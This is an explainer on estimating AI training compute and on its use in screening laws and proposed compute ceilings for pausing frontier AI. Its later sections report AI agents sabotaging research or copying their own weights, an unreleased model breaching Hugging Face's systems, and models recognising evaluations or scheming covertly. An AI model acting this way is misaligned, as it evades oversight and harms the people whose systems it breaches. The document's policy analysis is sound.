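# Training compute limits as a trigger for pausing frontier AI development

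## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest models take more than 10^26. Several proposals to pause frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) would forbid any training run that needs more than a fixed number of operations.

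A compute ceiling is a number of operations that a developer may not exceed when training a model. Rules like the European Union's AI Act use a milder measure, the screening threshold. A developer whose model passes it must report, test or submit to review, but may still train. Supporters of a ceiling accept that a count of operations measures danger only indirectly, but they favor it because a developer knows the number before the model exists and outsiders can check it. How well developers can predict the number and outsiders can check it depends on how it is estimated.

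### A total and a rate

One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, such as 0.37 × 12.5. Chips can perform more operations per second when they store these numbers with fewer digits, but FLOP counts usually ignore this difference in precision. *Estimation*, the methods page of the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, makes no adjustment for precision and counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, also advises against adjusting for precision.

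FLOP measures the number of operations performed, and FLOP/s measures how many a chip or cluster performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Many writers use "FLOPs", which some readers take as a plural and others as "per second", so Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP" for the quantity.

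Confusing FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s, a speed, would change what a statute makes illegal. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A developer owns 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The developer would reach the limit after about 290 days and have to stop. If the rule instead capped cluster speed at a level that allowed a 1,000-chip cluster, the same developer could lawfully train for two years and complete a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

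Large sites show the opposite error. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. At 40 per cent of peak, such a site would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours. A cap on speed would force its owner to shrink or close it even if it only answered customers' questions, whereas a cap on training totals would forbid only training runs above the limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete that many runs every month. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Heim and Koessler note that the American executive order on AI of October 2023 used both measures, setting one reporting requirement by training total and a separate one by cluster speed.

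### The two standard estimates

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them. The computer takes a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, measures how wrong the prediction was, and then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. The forward half costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward half costs about twice as much, so 4 more. That gives the first estimate:

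**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

If the developer goes through the same text more than once, every pass counts again. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These are roughly the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. A model twice as large would use the same compute if trained on half the text, so a model's size can't be worked out from its training compute alone. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process any one token, and only those count in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token therefore needs less compute than the 70-billion-parameter model above, given the same text.

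The second estimate starts from the machines:

**Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs, because chips sit idle while data moves out of memory or across the network. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Multiplying the chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

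The two formulas should agree. Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would perform in about 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 24 days at 30 per cent, or just under 15 days at 50 per cent. Someone who knew only the number of chips and the dates, and guessed the utilisation within that range, would therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.7 at most. Both Epoch AI and the Frontier Model Forum prefer the method based on parameter count where the details are available, though the forum accepts the chip-based method for a first estimate. The chip-based method is useful to a regulator because it requires no knowledge of the model's design, so a cloud company could apply it to its own customer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two methods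 as one possible way to check what a developer has declared.

A developer can also use either formula to estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to choose the model's size, assemble the text and reserve the chips by then.

Outsiders often cannot use either method, because the leading companies publish neither set of inputs. In those cases, Epoch AI uses a third method. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on standard tests, using models whose compute is known, and then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its public scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, the estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for one model whose true figure was 6.3 × 10^24, the same as in the example above. Under a limit of 10^25, that error would cause a lawful run to be classified as forbidden. Epoch AI also points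 out that compute estimates based on test scores cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts test scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces the grades. A "confident" estimate should have a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If a company reported in a technical paper that it had used 30,000 H100s for 45 days, the estimate would count as "confident". A "likely" estimate of 10^25 covers the range from 10^24 to 10^26.

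### From 10^22 to the largest models of 2026

Adding one to the exponent multiplies the compute by ten, so a ceiling of 10^27 allows a thousand times as much as one of 10^24 (often written as 1e24 in the literature). The table lists the worked example alongside Epoch AI's figures for real models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Developer and year |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 × 10^21 | ImageGPT | OpenAI, 2020 |
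| 1.0 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | Worked example: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP of training compute by May 2025. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025.

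The size of the largest training runs is much less certain. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release, even though it also found that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs may have gone unreported, since companies keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons.

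Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke with that habit on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and certain models took considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The total includes post-training, the later stages of training, according to a clarification by McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

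"Most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov said that Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos and Fable lines, may well have used more than 10^26, and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. These are one commenter's guesses, and Nesov's earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the company's mid-sized Opus 4 models came down after the announcement. It seems safe to say that the largest runs of late 2026 used more than 10^26 and that several of the year's strongest models used less. An outsider estimating compute from a model's quality would have got some of them wrong.

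### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The formula with the factor of 6 describes pre-training, the first and traditionally by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in post-training the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

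In 2024 it was reasonable to ignore the compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They advised regulators to count pre-training alone. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training improvements, though they used little compute, could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

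The line between training a model and running it has become harder to draw. Erben and colleagues describe training on text generated by other models and methods in which a model improves by practising against itself. Both consist largely of running a model, so it is unclear where training begins. A developer's newest flagship model also no longer necessarily has the biggest pre-training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training productively. Regulators and developers disagree about which operations to count. In discussions of compute limits, "training compute" normally means the compute used in pre-training and the later stages of the run that produced the finished model.

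Inference is running a finished model, for customers or inside the company. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. After 45 trillion tokens, a total that a popular product reaches, inference has used as much compute as training did. A ceiling on training compute does not limit inference.

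A model's training compute excludes most of the compute its developer uses for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and training combined. According to Epoch AI's earlier work, most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the smaller part went to the final runs that produced released models. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a minority of research spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, based on their stock market filings. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) assumes for its forecasts that 40 per cent of all AI compute goes to training released models, which looks high beside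 these figures.

A company uses the experiments to find out which training method works before it commits to a long and expensive run. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in the news outlet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calls them essential for this reason. The experiments also lead to better methods, which reduce the compute needed for the next model.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, that fleet would take about eight days to match the compute used to train Grok 4. A company of this size that kept every training run below 10^26 operations would still have nearly all of its machines free for other work.

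### Loss, capability and the idea of a proxy

Counting operations is useful because of an empirical pattern called a scaling law, in which test loss falls predictably as training compute grows, so long as the method and the kind of data stay the same. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one in four, the loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Test loss is the average over text that the model did not see in training. A scaling law usually has the form L = L₀ + a × C^(−b), where L is the test loss, C is the compute, L₀ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller runs. If b is 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent. Developers can forecast these steadily diminishing returns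 before they pay for the run.

Lower loss means that a model is better at predicting the next word, which is not harmful in itself. The scaling law does not specify the loss at which a model becomes able to find flaws in software or plan an experiment. Heim and Koessler say only that improvements in loss tend to go with improvements in capability. Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with the same pre-training loss can therefore have quite different skills.

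Training compute is therefore a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly measure the one they care about. Speed limits also rely on a proxy. A town wants to prevent crashes, and the danger of a crash depends on the driver, the brakes, the weather and who is crossing the road. Police cannot measure that danger as a car goes past, but they can measure its speed quickly and before anyone is hurt, and speed is related closely enough to the danger to be worth limiting. The limit will still stop some careful drivers on empty roads and miss some drunk drivers who stay under it.

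Training compute is linked to danger less directly than a car's speed is. More operations bring lower loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more danger, depending on who uses the model and what safeguards surround it. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, unlike that between a car's speed and the force of its impact, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, keeps lowering the number of operations that a given capability requires.

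## Screening thresholds in law and training ceilings in pause proposals

Governments have written screening thresholds into law, while compute ceilings exist only as proposals. Both are measured in FLOP and sometimes use the same number, so "a threshold of 10^25 FLOP" is ambiguous unless the reader knows what happens to a developer who crosses it.

### Laws that use compute to screen

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. As Heim and Koessler set out, the model's developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it. The presumption is rebuttable, so a developer may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate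 a model below the threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A company planning or conducting a larger training run had to notify the federal government, describe how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*,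 an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of June 2026, CSIS found no federal law on frontier models, only a voluntary scheme for companies to give officials early access to them.

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended because state legislatures adopted it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and modifications. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also provides for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Companies do not have to hire outside evaluators, but they must disclose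 whether they used any.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every frontier developer must publish transparency reports on its models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

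Illinois follows in 2027 with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

None of these laws forbids a training run of any size, and attempts to go further have failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer state bills. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the law now centers on disclosure. Even disclosure laws face federal opposition, as an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state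 AI laws in court.

A screening law can still work if its threshold is badly placed. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts them outside California's and New York's definitions, although some of them advanced the frontier. But a developer that has trained even one larger model still has to publish its framework and report incidents, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below its own threshold. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on paperwork and tests.

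### From GPT-4 as a yardstick to a number

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gave no compute figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so a competitor could compare a finished model with GPT-4 but could not tell in advance whether a planned run would break the pause.

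In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil recommended in *Taking control* that governments forbid the development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, which they described as "around the size of ChatGPT". Developers of systems below this cap but above some lower level would have to show affirmative evidence of safety. If governments could not impose the cap immediately, the paper recommended that they at least build the institutions to enforce it.

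The same two authors then drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21. Anyone developing or using a system between the two must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft calls both figures "imperfect proxies" and requires member states to meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

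The treaty Miotti and Wasil propose would ban much more than training. It forbids developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which was already on sale, used about twenty times that much compute, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. The treaty also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they take.

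### The ceilings proposed since 2025

The most detailed current proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI restated the plan in its *Summary* in May 2026.

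The draft keeps the 10^24 FLOP ceiling for new training but lets people use existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and their developers have published the weights. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can now stop people from running such models, but that governments can still stop large modifications.

A developer needs permission for any training run of 10^22 FLOP or more, although the draft calls this level the "Monitored Threshold". The developer must first give the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would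 reach the threshold in roughly a week, so a well-funded university group could need approval from both governments.

The technical body may also authorise runs above 10^24 for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower its total by changing the number format.

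Two other proposals put the ceiling a thousand times higher. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the total compute behind any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP. This total includes the operations used to train the model and to run it. He would also limit a system's speed to 10^20 FLOP/s. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example would reach that limit only if its copies, working together as one system, processed about 700 million tokens per second.

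The other proposal, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. These figures come from *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of enforcement methods by Koopmanschap and Barten. If the speed limit applies to the training cluster, developers would usually reach it before the training limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

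| Proposal | Forbidden above | Conditions start at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP: proof of safeguards |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP for training, 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP: written approval from inspectors |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP, 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s: licence |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP, 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s: reports to a regulator |

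Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's lower tier as licensing, but the provision that contains the figures covers only reporting, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and later through cryptographically verifiable totals. Aguirre proposes tiered safety and security standards separately.

The survey also lists a strict limit of 10^25 for a fifth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), but the paper's wording does not support this. Its section on pause thresholds mentions 10^25 as an example of what regulatory proposals often cite, "an initial ceiling, which, if crossed, trigger higher scrutiny". A level that triggers scrutiny is a screening threshold, even if the sentence calls it a ceiling, and the section adopts no figure of its own. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the survey's table may record what the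 earlier group had in mind. As published, though, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes how a "Compute Pause Button" would work and leaves the number to an expert panel that would revise it regularly.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and every frontier model since. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any run in Epoch AI's public data, where the largest, Grok 4, used about half that much. It would let the compute used in the largest runs about double before capping it.

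Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and they choose a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Aguirre wants a cap to prevent runaway superintelligence. He thinks it would have to be quite low to prevent dangerous human-level systems, so for those he relies mainly on strict legal liability and regulation.

### What a ceiling has to assume

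Heim and Koessler, the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, defend them only as an initial filter. They argue that a threshold should let regulators see where large-scale risks might arise and make companies spend enough on understanding them. Evaluations and risk assessments of the individual model should then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller risk assessment.

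They also argue that regulators should attach light, provisional requirements to crude proxies and save burdensome, final ones for measures that track risk more closely. A ban on training is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can be, so by this reasoning it should not rest on a proxy as crude as compute. They add that stricter requirements should, other things equal, start at higher thresholds. MIRI's ceiling does the opposite, because it forbids training at a tenth of the level where the EU starts to require notification and tests. The ceilings at 10^27 are consistent with the principle, because they are above the thresholds in existing law.

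The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, says that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2024) treats the threshold as a way for the law to find the models that deserve regulatory attention. But its list of scholars who support a training compute threshold does not distinguish between proposals for a national registry of large models, a scheme for cloud companies to identify their customers, and the global ban in Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control*. Someone can support the first two without accepting the ban.

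Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, and they use compute because nobody can confidently predict that before training. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a better measure can arrive in time. Heim and Koessler's second stage can begin only once there is a model to test, but Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently dangerous model must never exist, because governments would then have to control every use of it.

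A small calculation separates the assumptions. Suppose that a share p of the models above some line are dangerous and that each of those would cause harm H. Each safe model brings a benefit B, and testing catches a share d of the dangerous ones in time to stop them. A regulator who screens still suffers the harm that the tests miss. A regulator who forbids training loses the benefit of the safe models. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, a ban does better when:

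**p × (1 − d) × H > (1 − p) × B**

In an invented example, one model in a hundred is dangerous and each safe one is worth $10 billion. If testing stops nine in ten dangerous models, a ban is worthwhile only when H, the harm from releasing a dangerous model, exceeds $9.9 trillion. If testing stops none, H need only exceed $990 billion. Someone who considers human extinction a real possibility will readily put H above both figures, while someone who expects ordinary accidents and trusts the tests will not. A crude proxy can therefore justify a ban only with added premises about how bad the worst outcome is and how often tests would miss a dangerous model.

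The value of d also depends on the law, because even excellent tests prevent nothing if a company may release a model that fails them. The American state laws focus on disclosure, so they provide Heim and Koessler's filter but no mandatory capability limit. Anyone who rejects a ceiling on the grounds that screening is more precise therefore needs a screening law that can stop a model.

Heim and Koessler allow some precautions to rest on compute alone, provided that regulators can later remove those that prove unnecessary. A temporary pause does not clearly meet this condition, because in their scheme the evidence for removing a precaution comes from examining the model that crossed the threshold, and under a ceiling nobody trains that model. Anyone who proposes a ceiling therefore has to assume that enough evidence can come from smaller models or from general progress in safety research.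 Scher and colleagues suggest years of demonstrated success in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions, and they accept that the halt might last decades.

The legal presumptions differ in the same way. In the EU, a large training run creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer can contest. Under the MIRI draft, unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Developers can seek an exemption beforehand, but the draft provides no way for those who trained without one to show that their models were harmless.

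Setting a ceiling also means assuming that runs below it are safe enough or that another rule covers them. The formula above covers only models over the ceiling, and a developer who cannot exceed it has a strong incentive to get more out of the compute it may still use. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs. The EU can instead designate a dangerous small model when it finds one.

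Finally, a ceiling depends on other countries keeping to it, whereas New York can collect equally informative incident reports whatever China does. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped training, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

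## The argument for a limit fixed before training starts

Heim and Koessler would use a count of operations to decide which models deserve a closer look. Anyone who wants the count alone to decide whether a developer may train a model needs a further argument. Al Ramiah and colleagues give one version in their discussion of pause thresholds. Another appears in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post that explains the figures in the draft treaty. Put together, the argument has five premises:

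1. Some models could do catastrophic harm as soon as they exist, through use inside the company, theft or loss of control. The limit must therefore bind before training.
2. Nobody can calculate this risk from a track record, as regulators can in aviation.
3. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, need a trained model and can miss ways of failing that nobody has thought of.
4. Frontier models need a great deal of training compute, and the developer knows the amount in advance.
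5. When nobody knows where the danger starts, the limit should be cautious.

If all five hold, governments should forbid training above a cautiously low number of operations, without waiting for evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

### Harm before release

A dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists, according to MIRI. Scher and colleagues add that a model able to automate AI research would weaken the limit, because it could find methods that need less compute.

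The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes how AI agents working inside a company could sabotage its research, copy their own weights to outside machines, or win over human supporters. Some of this could happen during training. Tests just before release would come too late.

An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring all such runs.

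But harm before release does not by itself justify a ban on training. The essay compares AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work. A similar rule for AI would require developers to isolate and monitor a model during training. OpenAI took this approach after the breach, tightening the isolation of its research systems and extending automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning that gives its stronger models access to tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

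The choice between containment and a ban depends on how much harm a first failure would do. Hugging Face and OpenAI could both recover from the breach and learn from it. The MIRI draft targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If such an AI did so, nobody would be able to improve the security afterward. The first premise therefore supports a ceiling only for models whose first escape could be irreversible. For weaker models, compulsory security during training addresses the same danger and lets the training go ahead.

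### What a track record could show

Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where historical data and known failure modes allow precise estimates of risk. Advanced AI systems are new, opaque and fast-changing.

If n independent trials have all gone well, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30 million safe flights, the chance of a crash on the next one would be below one in ten million. Epoch AI counted 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that MIRI fears. The same rule puts the upper limit on their failure rate at about 0.9 per cent per model, which is far too high to be reassuring if the harm in question is human extinction. Even that figure assumes that the next model will resemble the earlier ones, but developers build each new model to do things that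 its predecessors could not.

Engineers can sometimes estimate the risk of an accident without a record of past ones. For a nuclear reactor, they use the known failure rates of its pumps and valves. Researchers cannot estimate a neural network's risk this way because they understand only fragments of what its parameters do.

The missing track record also weakens the case for alarm. Scher and colleagues base much of theirs on the fact that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so most gave a lower figure. These are opinions, and nobody can check them against past cases. The second premise is true, but without a track record a regulator can't show that the risk is either high or low, and has to judge how much caution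 is appropriate.

### Testing during training and forecasting before it

Evaluations need a model that is at least partly trained. A developer can test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through the run. The MIRI draft relies on such tests for runs below its ceiling. Its inspectors may ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if they see worrying capabilities or behavior.

The protection this gives depends on the speed of the tests. A developer training on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would get 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days. If a set of tests takes a week and training continues in the meantime, the model receives another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a quarter of the run, before anyone sees the results. Stopping the run for each test avoids this but leaves expensive chips idle. A checkpoint from pre-training is also hard to judge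 because it has not yet been through post-training. And a checkpoint that fails the test is already a dangerous model that someone could steal.

The total compute used in a training run rises at a known rate, so a developer can stop just short of a compute limit. But a capability may appear between two tests, so a developer could cross a capability threshold by accident, as MIRI points out.

The other way to avoid waiting for the finished model is to forecast its abilities from smaller training runs. MIRI argues that this is inadequate for two reasons. Scaling laws predict loss, not abilities, and the test scores that might connect the two are a doubtful guide to performance in real use. The laws also hold only for fixed methods and data, but both are improving quickly.

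The second reason is a good objection to forecasting where the whole field will be in three years, but a weaker one to forecasting the result of a single training run. A developer about to start a run has already chosen its method and data, and could test the same recipe at a hundredth of the scale. It would still be uncertain how loss translates into ability and what effect reinforcement learning will have. MIRI allows that solid predictions might become possible during a halt if progress in methods and data really stopped, in which case forecasting would work best under the restrictions that its weakness is supposed to justify.

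OpenAI used evidence from small runs in roughly this way in August 2026, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied the model's behavior and checked its safeguards with smaller-scale training and evaluations. This set a condition before training based on evidence rather than a fixed number of operations. But OpenAI chose the condition itself and decided when it had met it, and small runs can't show abilities that appear only in large ones.

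### How far evaluations can be trusted

The best case for evaluations also comes from OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests of Astra, a model still in development, could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also reported that the Astra results and the Hugging Face breach had led it to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical level, and by late October OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

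An evaluation found a dangerous capability before release, and OpenAI slowed down because of it, without a compute ceiling. But Astra already existed when the tests first indicated the danger, and OpenAI needed another 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. People who think a Critical model is manageable will see this as a success, but those who fear a much stronger model will point out that the warning came too late to prevent the model from being built.

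Other tests have given less clear results. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

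Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected this in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. It also discusses OpenAI's training against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

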